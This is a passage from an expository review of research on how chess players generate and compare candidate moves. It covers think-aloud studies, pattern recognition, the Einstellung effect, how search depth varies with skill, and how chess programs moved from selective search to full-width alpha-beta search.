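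That argument covers calculation over many seconds. It doesn't rule out that a strong player sees several good moves together in the first moment of looking at a position and can only name them one after another. The same could happen in the pauses between calculations. De Groot wrote that he would have needed film, and perhaps recordings of eye movements and brain activity, to register every outward sign of what went on in those pauses.

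### Kotov's advice

Not all players think returning to a move is sensible. The best-known advice against it comes from the Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov, whose book *Think Like a Grandmaster* popularised the term "candidate moves". According to Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, Kotov told players to identify all the candidates before analysing any of them, and then to go down each branch of the tree only once. He thought going back showed a lack of confidence and wasted time on the clock.

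Hardly anyone in the experiments followed Kotov's rule of examining each branch only once. Only two of de Groot's 46 protocols contain no re-investigation. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict with the rule, because re-investigation includes returning to the same first move to examine a new branch, which the rule allows. But players also went over the same branches again, as the college player did in more than a quarter of his steps.

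The players also didn't list all their candidate moves before examining them. C2 was in his seventh episode before he examined the bishop move that he finally played. The expert in Gobet's study took up a new queen move in his tenth episode, after eight minutes.

Kotov was giving advice, so he wasn't necessarily wrong just because players ignore it. Someone who remembered every line perfectly, and knew from the start how much they needed to know about each move, would gain nothing by examining a branch twice. Real players can't do either. A quick first look helps them decide which moves deserve more time, and what they learn about one move can change how much they need to know about another. They repeat some calculation as a result, as do chess programs that use iterative deepening, which means searching to a shallow depth and then starting again deeper.

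Exeter Chess Club adds that not all strong players use Kotov's method and that it suits mainly tactical positions. It makes most sense when a player can calculate a branch to a clear result and so has no reason to reopen it. In a position like de Groot's C, where the lines end in uncertain judgements, a player who refused to revisit them would have to trust his first impression of every move.

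## Where do the candidates come from, and is the first usually the best?

Strong players probably find most of their candidate moves by recognizing familiar arrangements of pieces, which bring suitable moves to mind without calculation. The first move a good player thinks of is usually reasonable, but in the option-generation experiments with chess players, it was clearly better than the next ideas only among masters. Even a master can miss a stronger move because a familiar one came to mind first.

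### Moves stored with patterns

This account comes from research on memory. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a position and asked them to rebuild it. As Gobet and Charness recount, a master did much better than weaker players with structured positions, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. A good general memory would have helped with both. Chase and Simon concluded that a master knows a great many chunks. He can remember a real position as a few large groups of pieces, while a weaker player needs a larger number of smaller groups.

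In their theory, recognising a chunk also gives the player access to other knowledge, such as which move to play, which plan to follow or who stands better. Suppose White has a queen on g4 and a knight on f5, and Black's king stands on g8 behind a pawn on g7. An experienced player has seen this attack many times, so the queen's capture on g7 comes to mind at once. The knight protects the queen there, and the capture is often checkmate. The player still has to check whether another black piece guards g7 in this position.

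Simon and a colleague estimated that a player needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to reach master level. Later estimates from simulations were 300,000 or more for a grandmaster. These estimates come from computer models of how players remember positions, so they don't measure how many moves a player has stored with the patterns.

Gobet and Simon revised the theory in the 1990s, partly because players remember new positions better than it predicted. For instance, a distracting task barely harms their recall, which is hard to explain if they store new information slowly. The revised theory adds templates, large chunks with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for a familiar opening might have the pawns and the castled kings as its core, and a slot for a bishop that can stand on either of two squares. Players can fill the slots quickly, and templates let them think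 about plans as well as single moves.

Eye movements suggest that recognition happens early enough to supply the first candidates. Charness and colleagues recorded where players looked while choosing a move. Experts were more likely than intermediate players to look at important squares in their first five glances, which together took little more than a second. In a simpler task on a small board, experts also seemed to take in two attacks on a king at the same time, whereas weaker players seemed to check one and then the other. This is some evidence that strong players process relations between pieces in parallel, but it doesn't show that they consider two moves at once.

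The memory experiments don't directly show that players associate moves with chunks. Dennis Holding and a colleague tested the theory with partly random positions, which contain fewer familiar patterns. Stronger players remembered these positions no better after eight seconds, but they still chose better moves after a few minutes. Schultetus and Charness later repeated the experiment and also tested the players' memory after they had chosen a move. This time the stronger players remembered more, and the researchers suggested that these players had formed new patterns while thinking. Even if so, the players must have found some of their moves before they had those patterns. Recognition is therefore unlikely to be the only source of candidates.

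### Recognition proposes moves and search tests them

Gobet's SEARCH model, published in 1997, combines recognition with calculation. From the current position, the model generates a move either by fast recognition of chunks and templates or by slower rules of thumb. It then makes the move in a simulated "mind's eye", generates a reply in the same way, and continues along the line. Each imagined move takes two seconds. The picture of the board gradually fades, which makes the next move harder to find.

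An episode ends when the model's picture of the position becomes too blurred, when the model has evaluated the position, or when no further move comes up. The evaluation can come from recognition or, failing that, from rules of thumb. Using rules of thumb takes ten seconds, so a five-ply line that ends with them takes at least 20 seconds.

In the model, stronger players have more chunks, so they recognise more moves, need the slow methods less often, and can calculate further before their mental picture of the position fades. Depth therefore increases with skill, but by less and less as players improve. Recognition supplies the candidate at the start of an episode and many of the moves within it, which fits the narrow episodes in the think-aloud protocols.

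SEARCH uses probabilities to calculate quantities such as the depth and speed of a search at a given skill level, but it doesn't play chess. It can't predict which moves a master will think of in a real position, or whether the first will be better than the second, so researchers have to ask players.

### Is the first move better than the next ones?

If the most familiar patterns bring up their moves first, a strong player's first idea should usually be a good one. In 2003, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab drew on research with athletes to propose the "take the first" rule, in which experienced people think of options roughly in order of quality. Experts following the rule stop after three or four options and choose the first more than 60 per cent of the time.

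The first move a player thinks of can be better than a random legal move without being better than his later ideas. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, six of them decent and about equally strong. If a player only ever thinks of those six, his first idea will usually be better than a random legal move, but no better than his third. "Take the first" relies on the first idea being better than the later ones.

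*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) reports an early experiment that is often cited as showing that strong players name their best options first. Move quality was harder to judge then, because no chess engine was yet reliably stronger than the best human players.

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players, most of them at a European university championship in Budapest. Each player saw four printed positions, two that turned on tactics and two that called for long-term planning. Players had 15 seconds to write down the best move, then 45 seconds to list their candidates, then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters scored the moves from 1 to 5, taking a modern engine's evaluations into account.

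| Group | Mean rating | Players | Mean number of moves listed | Mean move quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2506 | 10 | 3.58 | 3.75 |
| Experts | 2227 | 14 | 3.04 | 3.26 |
| Advanced players | 1659 | 10 | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The players listed 3.11 moves on average. Among the masters, the first move scored significantly higher than the second and third, which did not differ from each other. The first moves of the experts and advanced players showed no such advantage. Many of these players gave no second or third move, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

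Masters' quick choices were also about as good as their choices after four more minutes, while the other two groups seemed to gain from the extra time. But even good players differed in their first ideas. Together, the 34 players came up with about eight different first moves for each position.

### A larger test with weaker players

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with 92 players recruited through the German Chess Association. They used the same four positions and the same time limits. The players had an average official rating below 2000 and ranged in age from 9 to 72.

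These players listed 2.2 moves on average and chose the first one in 37.3 per cent of cases. Their first moves scored slightly higher than their later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raab and colleagues conclude that "take the first" works reliably only at higher levels of skill, which agrees with the earlier result for masters.

Raab and colleagues also say that their players relied on the rule, but the players kept their first move 37.3 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence for that. Someone choosing at random from a list of two or three moves would pick the first between a third and a half of the time. (The comparison is rough, because players could also switch to a new move during the last four minutes.) Players kept their first move more often in the planning positions (47 per cent) than in the tactical ones (28 per cent), the opposite of what the researchers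 had expected.

The scores also don't fit well with their conclusion that players' intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones. The average grandmaster-based score rose from 2.32 for the quick choice to 2.93 after the extra time, so at this level the first idea seems to need further thought before it can be trusted.

The lack of a clear order may be partly due to the positions. One of them has six good moves, so a player's first and third ideas could both be fine. The scoring was also imperfect. In that position, the official best move is bishop to b4, but the engine rates two other bishop moves higher. Errors like this make it harder to detect a real difference between first and later ideas.

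It is also unclear what the average of 2.2 includes. Elsewhere in their results, Raab and colleagues give an average of 1.89 moves entered during the 45 seconds. If that leaves out the move from the first 15 seconds, the total would be 2.89, close to the 2.75 for the advanced players in the earlier experiment. These data support only a rough estimate of two or three moves in the first minute.

### Why did stronger players list more moves?

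Raab and colleagues predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but they listed more. In the two tactical positions, players with higher ratings tended to list more moves, whichever type of rating was used. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.46, so rating accounted for 6 to 21 per cent of the variation in the number of moves listed. The link was weaker in the planning positions and disappeared for official ratings. Masters had also listed the most moves in 2022, although that difference was not significant.

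This seems to contradict Gobet's protocols, in which masters examined about half as many candidates as class A players. The time limit may be one reason. Some of the 2026 players complained that they had too little time to work out and enter their moves. Stronger players recognise moves faster, so they can list more of them in the 45 seconds. Medvegy and colleagues had already suggested that their weaker players might have listed more moves with more time.

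Gobet's players had up to half an hour, and his masters' total may be low partly because many of them found the winning move and stopped. When everyone has the same short time, the number of moves considered depends mainly on speed, so the two kinds of experiment can give different results without either being wrong.

Having to type the moves may have made this worse, especially for players unused to entering chess notation on a computer. But the 2022 players wrote on paper and showed the same pattern, so typing can't be the whole explanation.

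The tasks also require different things of players. In an option-generation task, a player can list a move because it looks plausible, without intending to calculate it. A stronger player may know more plausible moves and still choose to examine fewer of them.

The range of playing strength is a less convincing explanation. Gobet's counts peaked among class A players, so a sample of mostly weaker players might show only the rise towards that peak. But the masters in the 2022 experiment were stronger than Gobet's, and they listed more moves than anyone else.

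The time limit and the difference between listing moves and examining them seem to explain most of the conflict, though nobody has tested this by giving the same players both tasks. Stronger players may think of more moves at first and then seriously examine fewer, so we can't yet say simply that they think of fewer moves.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The option-generation experiments measure the order in which moves come to mind, but they don't show whether the first move affects the player's chances of finding the others. Research on the Einstellung effect (*Einstellung* is German and here means a mental set) shows that when a familiar solution comes to mind, it can keep someone from finding a better one.

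Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, which took five moves. In this famous combination, White sacrifices the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. The other mate was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

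Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw almost the same position, but with one black bishop on a different square, so that only the shorter mate worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version, which showed how hard the shorter mate was to find without the familiar smothered mate.

Both mates begin with the same queen check, so the familiar line kept players from seeing another line that starts with the same candidate move. In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues used positions in which the familiar and better solutions began with different moves, and gave players five minutes to find the best move. The table shows how many players found the better solution in each experiment, with the second column of results averaged over four positions.

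| Players | Familiar solution available? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters and international masters | Yes | 75% | 92% |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters (rated 2000 to 2200) | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C (rated 1400 to 1600) | No | 0% | 47% |

Every strong player who missed the better solution found it once the familiar one was no longer available. When both solutions were available, masters did about as well as class B players did with only the better one available. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution lowered performance by about three standard deviations of chess skill, or 600 rating points.

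That figure isn't a general measure of the effect, because most of the groups had eight to 12 players and the size of the effect depends on the position. All the strong players solved a fifth, easier problem even though it also had a familiar solution.

The strongest players did better for two reasons. In the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move immediately about half the time, compared with 9 per cent for candidate masters. The strongest players were also more likely to find the best move when another came to mind first. In three of the four positions, grandmasters and international masters found it in 11 of 12 such cases, masters in 13 of 24, and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

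Bilalić and colleagues explain this by the strength of memories. A common combination is linked to many chunks, so it comes to mind quickly. A rarer solution has fewer links and takes longer, but a grandmaster has seen it often enough to recall it soon after the common one. On this account, the first idea is the most familiar one. It is often also the best, because players learn moves that work, but the researchers deliberately used positions where it wasn't, so the failure rates don't measure how often first ideas are wrong in ordinary games.

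### Did the players really look for alternatives?

All the players in the first experiment said they were looking for a shorter mate after seeing the smothered one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, checked this by recording the eye movements of candidate masters. The players kept looking at squares that mattered for the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for something else, and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one. Players who saw the version without the smothered mate first looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares, then turned to the key squares shortly before they found the answer.

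In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet argue that a player's first idea directs attention to information that supports it. The player then notices more evidence for that idea and less for any other, and so becomes more confident in it.

A simpler cause of some of the failures is that the players stopped looking very soon. In the first experiment, candidate masters spent a median of eight seconds searching for a shorter mate. A comparable group in the eye-movement research, who had never seen the version with the smothered mate, needed 37 seconds on average to find the short mate. Eight seconds would often have been too little even without a distraction. Bilalić and colleagues reply that successful players searched no longer than unsuccessful ones. That shows stronger players were quicker, but it doesn't show that the weaker ones would still have failed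 with another half a minute.

Stopping early can't explain everything, though. Players who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the short mate once it was the only solution, about twice as long as players who had not seen the smothered mate. The old idea apparently kept interfering even though it no longer worked.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports a similar pattern in 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position, the familiar move was good but another was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move and kept looking at that part of the board, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. This result comes from a single position, and players may look longer at a move because they have already decided to play it.

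In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the club players avoided it, and both groups gradually turned their attention away from it. A first idea seems to block others mainly when it is good enough to keep, because a player who calculates that it fails has a reason to look for something else.

### How candidates compete

In these experiments, adding a familiar solution made the better solution much harder to find. The first candidate influences which others players notice and whether they keep looking. The results are hard to explain if players think of several moves together and judge each one independently, because the familiar solution would then only add a move to the list.

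A player can also think of the right idea but dismiss it too soon. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave 12 players a position from an opening they knew well. The correct plan closely resembled one they had just rightly rejected in a similar position. Most of them mentioned it but judged it bad, and the only players who went on to choose it were four of the five grandmasters. The best players were unhappy with their other plans too, so they went back and examined this one more closely.

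The eye movements can't show what happens before a player becomes aware of a move. The better move may not come to mind at all while the player is attending to the familiar one. Or memory may begin to retrieve both but retrieve the more familiar one first. Bilalić and colleagues discuss a theory that describes memory as this kind of race between stored examples. Several moves could then be briefly active, even though the player reports only one. In an earlier Einstellung experiment by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, most players noticed only the familiar solution, but the only grandmaster tested saw both.

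## When do players search more widely or more deeply?

Chess players can search far more than de Groot's and Gobet's averages suggest. In one experiment with very hard positions, a grandmaster and an international master each went through several hundred positions in half an hour, compared with an average of 58 for the Swiss masters. The number of candidate moves they examined ranged from one to 13, but didn't rise in step with the amount of search.

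### Holding's case for search

In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, Dennis Holding argued that Chase and Simon had overstated the importance of memory for patterns. In his view, stronger players win because they search further, judge the positions they reach more accurately, and know more about chess in general.

De Groot had found no reliable difference in depth between grandmasters and experts, but Holding argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect one. Later experiments with weaker players did find differences. Holding also cited his own experiment with partly random positions, in which stronger players chose better moves even though they didn't recall the positions better. He concluded that strong players search much deeper than de Groot had thought, and also wider.

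In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) replied that Holding had misread Chase and Simon's theory, which never claimed that masters do without search. In that theory, a player imagines a move, recognises new patterns in the resulting position, and uses them to find the next move. A memory test on the starting position therefore misses most of the patterns a player uses while calculating. Gobet and Simon accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but not that they search wider.

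Their answer removes the supposed conflict between recognition and search, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Recognising patterns should help a player calculate further, because moves come to mind more easily, but it should also let him stop sooner, because he can judge a position with less calculation. Without an estimate of how strong each effect is, the theory is consistent with a master searching a great deal or hardly at all.

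The Swiss experiment found no statistically significant difference in how many positions masters and weaker players went through. Masters, experts and class A players all averaged between 56 and 59, and class B players averaged 34. If skill depended mainly on search, masters should have gone through more positions than weaker players. Gobet also found that players' ratings accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of their chosen moves, and still for 18 per cent after he allowed for depth and the number of positions. Strong players evidently had some advantage beyond the amount they searched. Pattern recognition is an obvious possibility, but the experiment didn't measure it directly.

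### How much deeper do stronger players look?

In 1981, Neil Charness gave players up to ten minutes per position and found that mean search depth increased by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. At that rate, someone 800 points stronger looks only two plies further on average. His players were rated from 1284 to 2004, so the strongest were barely experts. We can't infer from this result whether stronger players also examined more candidate moves.

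Gobet found a similar increase, 0.6 ply per 200 rating points, in a sample that reached 2450. He also counted candidate moves, and their number rose and fell with no steady trend across skill levels. The depth of a player's longest line hardly depended on skill either. A long line may even be a sign of weakness. The longest in the Swiss sample, at 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions he was reaching, so he kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand.

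Charness suspected that depth stops increasing at high levels of skill. Pertti Saariluoma's 1990 results, from tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, suggest that it may even fall. Masters rated around 2200 searched the most, averaging 52 positions and a depth of 5.1 moves. An international master and a grandmaster averaged only 23 positions and 3.6 moves. These figures suggest that the two strongest players followed fewer separate lines, but they don't show whether those players considered fewer candidate moves, since several lines can start from the same candidate.

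Gobet suggests that improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, which helps them search faster and deeper. Only later do they learn to judge positions well enough to cut the search short. Search would then increase with skill at first and decrease at the highest levels. But Saariluoma seems to have tested only one player at each of the two top levels, and very strong players may already have known the ideas in his tactical positions.

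### What happens in very hard positions

The results of these experiments may disagree because the positions differed in difficulty. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet tested this idea by choosing very complex positions, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011). *Adaptive expert decision making* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2004) reports that stronger players searched deeper and faster and examined many more positions. Some of the values for strong masters were ten times those in earlier research.

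Campitelli's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise* (2003), describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Campitelli tested only four players, who thought aloud for up to 30 minutes per position. The first position was de Groot's position C, with de Groot's instructions. The second was a composed endgame that mainly required wide search, and the third was a middle-game position that mainly required deep search. He told the players that the second and third positions each had a single solution.

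The table shows how many candidate moves each player examined and how many positions he reached, counting repeats. A technical fault spoiled the class B player's third protocol.

| Player (rating) | Position C: candidates | Position C: positions | Endgame: candidates | Endgame: positions | Middle game: candidates | Middle game: positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (2550) | 13 | 310 | 4 | 313 | 4 | 487 |
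| International master (2500) | 9 | 374 | 4 | 385 | 1 | 456 |
| Expert (2100) | 8 | 144 | 2 | 186 | 6 | 128 |
| Class B (1750) | 9 | 90 | 14 | 86 | – | – |

The two strongest players always reached far more positions than the other two. Many of these were repeats, but even excluding them, the grandmaster averaged 182 positions (down from 370) and the class B player about 59 (down from 88), still a threefold difference. Mean depth increased by 2.4 plies per 200 rating points, about four times Gobet's figure. That slope is very uncertain with only four players, but it is hard to dismiss the difference between the grandmaster's average depth of nearly 14 plies and the class B player's of under three.

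The number of candidate moves follows no such pattern. In the middle-game position, the international master spent the full half-hour on one candidate, followed one of its lines for 28 plies, and found the solution. In the endgame, the expert solved the problem after examining two candidates, while the class B player examined 14 and chose a poor move. He probably kept trying new moves because none seemed to work.

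Campitelli nevertheless concludes that the masters searched more widely. He counted the distinct lines in each player's search, including branches at every depth, and found averages of about 44 for the grandmaster, 43 for the international master, 18 for the expert and 21 for the class B player. In the middle game, the international master considered only one candidate move but searched 41 lines from it. Gobet and Simon's claim that stronger players don't search wider may well hold for the moves available in the current position but not for positions further down the tree.

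In the middle-game position, the grandmaster also followed several lines on each visit to a candidate, averaging five branches and 35 positions per episode. He presumably still worked through them one after another. The Swiss masters averaged about six positions per episode. The expert and the class B player followed almost a single line on each visit, averaging 1.4 and 1.2 branches per episode.

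### The same position, sixty years apart

Campitelli reused de Groot's position C, so his players can be compared with the five de Groot tested on it. De Groot's players considered an average of 5.6 candidate moves and 77 positions. Campitelli's four players averaged 9.8 candidate moves and 230 positions, although two of them were much weaker than anyone in de Groot's group.

Much of the difference in the number of candidates comes from how long the players thought. De Groot's players thought for 18.6 minutes on average and Campitelli's for 28.4. Both groups considered a new candidate move about once every three minutes, close to the rate in the Swiss experiment. If de Groot's players had continued at the same rate for another ten minutes, they would have examined between eight and nine moves.

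Time explains less of the difference in the number of positions searched. Campitelli's players reached about eight positions a minute, twice as many as de Groot's. Former world champion Euwe stopped after seven minutes and 25 positions, whereas Campitelli's grandmaster used all his time and reached 310. Campitelli thinks some of de Groot's players had trouble treating the task as a real game, since de Groot had to remind two of the five to do so. Euwe may also have seen no need to calculate further. The extra search didn't reliably produce a better move in this position. On Campitelli's five-point scale, the grandmaster's move scored 3 and the class B player's scored 4.

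Modern players seem to search faster. Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, asked 22 players, half of them grandmasters or international masters, to think aloud about two positions. The titled players searched faster than the experts and class A players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still regard their results as supporting de Groot's overall conclusions. They stress a difference in speed, which doesn't settle whether players now examine more candidate moves.

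### Playing with little time

If strong players rely mainly on recognition, they should still play well when they have little time to calculate. Supporters of this theory have cited two sets of games as evidence. In 1988, Calderwood and colleagues compared normal games, at a little over two minutes per move, with five-minute games, at about six seconds per move. Two grandmasters rated the moves and saw little difference. Gobet and Simon later examined matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. His median result corresponded to a rating of 2682, still strong grandmaster level.

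Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst criticised both studies in 2003. In the first, grandmasters' ratings of the moves had failed to separate masters from class B players even in normal games. A measure that can't detect such a large difference in skill can't show that fast play does little harm to the quality of play. They also pointed out that Gobet and Simon hadn't reported how much Kasparov's results varied. The middle half of his results covered about 200 rating points, so some were much weaker or stronger than his typical result.

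Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to find blunders in top grandmasters' games. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. When they played at the rapid speed without seeing the board, they made 7.63. Chabris and Hearst took the increase from classical to rapid games as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had suggested.

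Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the same numbers could support the view that players rely on recognition. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only about 36 per cent more blunders. He would have expected a larger increase if their skill depended mainly on how many positions they searched. He also noted that the program detected only gross errors, while top players often lose by accumulating small ones.

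When the number of positions searched falls to a sixth, the loss of depth depends on how many moves are considered at each step. A program that tries all 30 moves at every step would lose only about half a ply, while a player who considers two would lose about two and a half. The number of extra blunders to expect therefore depends on how selective the player's search was, which can't be determined from the games. Gobet acknowledged that nobody could say whether the increase in blunders was large without either a numerical prediction or the blunder rates of weaker players.

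None of these comparisons included a count of candidate moves. A player in a hurry might examine fewer moves, or examine the same ones less deeply, and we can't tell which from the quality of his play. Campitelli did show how much strong players can do with hardly any time to compare moves. He showed players 49 tactical problems for five seconds each, then gave them another five seconds to name the first move of the solution. The grandmaster got 23 right, the international master 18, the expert four and the class B player two. The problems came from a training book and illustrated typical tactical ideas, so they favoured players who already knew those ideas.

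### Evidence from larger samples

Think-aloud experiments are slow to analyse, so they rarely include more than a few dozen players. Researchers can also infer how people search from the moves they choose. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses this method with a game simpler than chess, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board.

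Van Opheusden and colleagues built a program that scores a position by its features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It extends the line that looks best for both sides and drops moves that look much worse than the rest. It also skips features at random, as an inattentive person might. For each player, the researchers adjusted the program until its choices matched that player's moves as closely as possible. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line in the program's search.

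Planning depth increased by about one move over five sessions in a group of 30 people, and by a similar amount among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. People also planned about 0.6 of a move deeper when they had 20 seconds per move instead of five, but they didn't play any better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

The estimated depths of four to six moves are probably too high, because the program often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Van Opheusden and colleagues got lower estimates when they let it stop early. The increase in depth with experience is more reliable, since it appeared under different versions of the program. The study's main results are about depth. The program has a setting for how readily it drops inferior moves, but the study doesn't report how many candidate moves people considered.

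Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million online chess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. For each position, they had the chess engine Stockfish choose a move after a shallow search and again after a deep one, and measured the benefit of thinking as how much better the second move was. Players spent longer on positions where this benefit was larger, and the relationship was stronger among better players. *Adaptive decision making in the wild* reports that in games played under time pressure, winners were more accurate than their opponents mainly in highly critical positions.

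These results make it unlikely that players search the same amount on every move, but they don't show how players use the extra time. A player who thinks for an extra minute may consider a new candidate move, or may return to an earlier one and check a reply he had missed.

### What changes the number of candidates?

Players tend to examine more candidates when no move convinces them. The position may have no clear solution, as in position C, or it may have one that the player can't find, as with the class B player in the endgame. Players then add candidates as they spend more time, roughly one every three minutes in the think-aloud experiments. Difficulty alone doesn't make players search more widely. The middle-game position was hard for everyone, but the international master needed only one candidate because the difficulty lay in calculating where it led.

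A player should also consider more moves when several are nearly equal in value, since none of them stands out. This should lead to a long comparison mainly when he can't yet tell that the moves are nearly equal, or suspects that one of them hides a serious flaw. Once he realises that they are about equally good, he has little to gain from comparing them further, and the benefit of thinking is close to zero by the measure Russek and colleagues used.

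Players also consider fewer moves when they have a clear win, as in position A, but only if they recognise it. Forced moves lower the count more directly, since a player in check may have only two or three legal moves. When the opponent has few replies, a player can follow one candidate move deeply without many branches, which favours depth over width. These experiments didn't vary the number of forced replies separately, so they don't measure the size of this effect.

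## How many candidates does a good search need?

The best number of candidates depends on how much the searcher can examine, how good its first suggestions are and how much effort it takes to switch between moves. The chess programs that became dominant in the 1970s examined every legal move, while AlphaZero puts nearly all its effort into a few, and both were the strongest of their time. In mathematical models of the trade-off between breadth and depth, the best number is two under some assumptions and ten or more under others.

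### Searching a few moves or all of them

Most early chess programs were type B in Shannon's sense, searching only moves that looked plausible. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* lists how many moves some of them tried at each ply. Alex Bernstein's program tried seven moves at each of four plies. The Kotok-McCarthy program tried four at the first ply, then three, two and two, and followed a single move for another four plies. Its search therefore had at most 48 lines of eight plies each, roughly the shape of a human search. Mac Hack pruned less, trying 15 moves at each of the first two plies.

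During the 1970s, programs that searched every move replaced those that searched only a few selected moves. Alpha-beta, a method for skipping moves that can't affect the result, made this practical.

Shannon's small tree, with three moves for White and three replies to each, shows how it works. Suppose the program starts with White's best move, checks all three replies, and finds that the move is worth +1. It then turns to White's other two moves. It can drop each one as soon as it finds a Black reply that makes it worth less than +1, because Black would play that reply or one even better for Black. If the first reply it checks is enough both times, the program looks at five end positions instead of nine. Either way, it finds the same value as a full search.

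The saving is greatest when the program tries the best move first at every position. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the number of end positions in that case:

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

Here b is the number of moves at each position and d is the depth in plies. The brackets round d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. For Shannon's tree, the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For a chess search six plies deep with 35 moves at each position, it gives 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749. Without alpha-beta, the search would examine 35⁶ end positions, or about 1.8 billion.

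A program that does this examines all 35 moves, but very unequally. The first move accounts for 44,099 of the 85,749 end positions, and each of the other 34 accounts for 1,225, because the program has to work out what the first move is worth but only has to show that Black has an adequate answer to each of the others. Applying the formula for the effective number of candidates to these shares gives about 3.7. So even a search that examines every move can divide its effort much as if it had a handful of candidates.

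### Why the selective programs lost

Alpha-beta removed much of the computational advantage of considering only a few moves. Bernstein's seven moves at each of four plies lead to 2,401 end positions if the program searches them all. With alpha-beta and perfect move ordering, a program can get the result of a full four-ply search, with 35 moves at each ply, by examining 2,449 end positions.

That comparison makes the full-width program look better than it should, because a selective program can use alpha-beta too. With seven moves per position and perfect ordering, it could search seven plies ahead by examining 2,743 end positions. Selectivity would still add about three plies, so it must have had a drawback that outweighed the extra depth for the programs that gave it up.

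Programs that searched only a short list of moves were leaving out good ones. Suppose a program's list includes the best move on 95 per cent of its turns. If its omissions are independent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of getting through a 40-move game without leaving out the best move. Many omissions do no harm, because the second-best move is often nearly as good. But the program also makes a list at every position in its search tree, and if it leaves out the opponent's only good reply, it can mistake a losing move for a winning one.

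Berliner and McConnell (1994), in "B* Probability Based Search", note that programs which discarded unpromising moves often failed when they had to defend. Useful attacking moves tend to be captures or checks, which are easy to recognise, but useful defensive moves are much harder to describe in advance.

Marsland describes how the program Blitz made the change. It originally used a quick evaluation to discard some moves at every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. On a faster computer it switched to searching every move, and as Cray Blitz it won the world computer championship in 1983. In 1980, the full-width program Belle had beaten Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, in a playoff for the title. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search can make up for a lack of knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, and Belle also had special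 hardware, but the selective programs didn't recover.

Selective (type B) programs lost to rivals that needed little computation to evaluate a position, ran on fast hardware and had only crude rules for choosing moves. The Chess Programming Wiki describes most current programs as closer to type A, but with some of the selectivity of type B.

### Learning the order by searching

Alpha-beta relies on trying good moves first, but the program has to search to find out which moves are good. Iterative deepening gets around this by repeating the search one ply deeper each time, starting with the move that came out best in the previous search.

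Without alpha-beta, the five shallower searches add only 3 per cent to the work of a six-ply search with 35 moves per position, because nearly all the end positions are at the last ply. With perfect alpha-beta they add 56 per cent, but the total is still far less work than searching in a bad order. Starting again at each depth also means the program always has a move ready if its time runs out.

The idea resembles progressive deepening, which the Chess Programming Wiki's *Adriaan de Groot* credits de Groot with introducing in his book. The resemblance is only partial, because a player returns to a few moves that seem worth examining further, whereas a full-width program returns to all of them.

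### Comparing the favourite with its rivals

Berliner and McConnell thought more than 99 per cent of the positions in a full-width search were ones no good player would consider examining. They wanted a program that searched more like de Groot's players, by comparing the move that currently looked best with its rivals. Their method, B* search, doesn't fix the number of candidates. It searches where it is most likely to help establish that one move is clearly better than the rest, and stops once it has done so.

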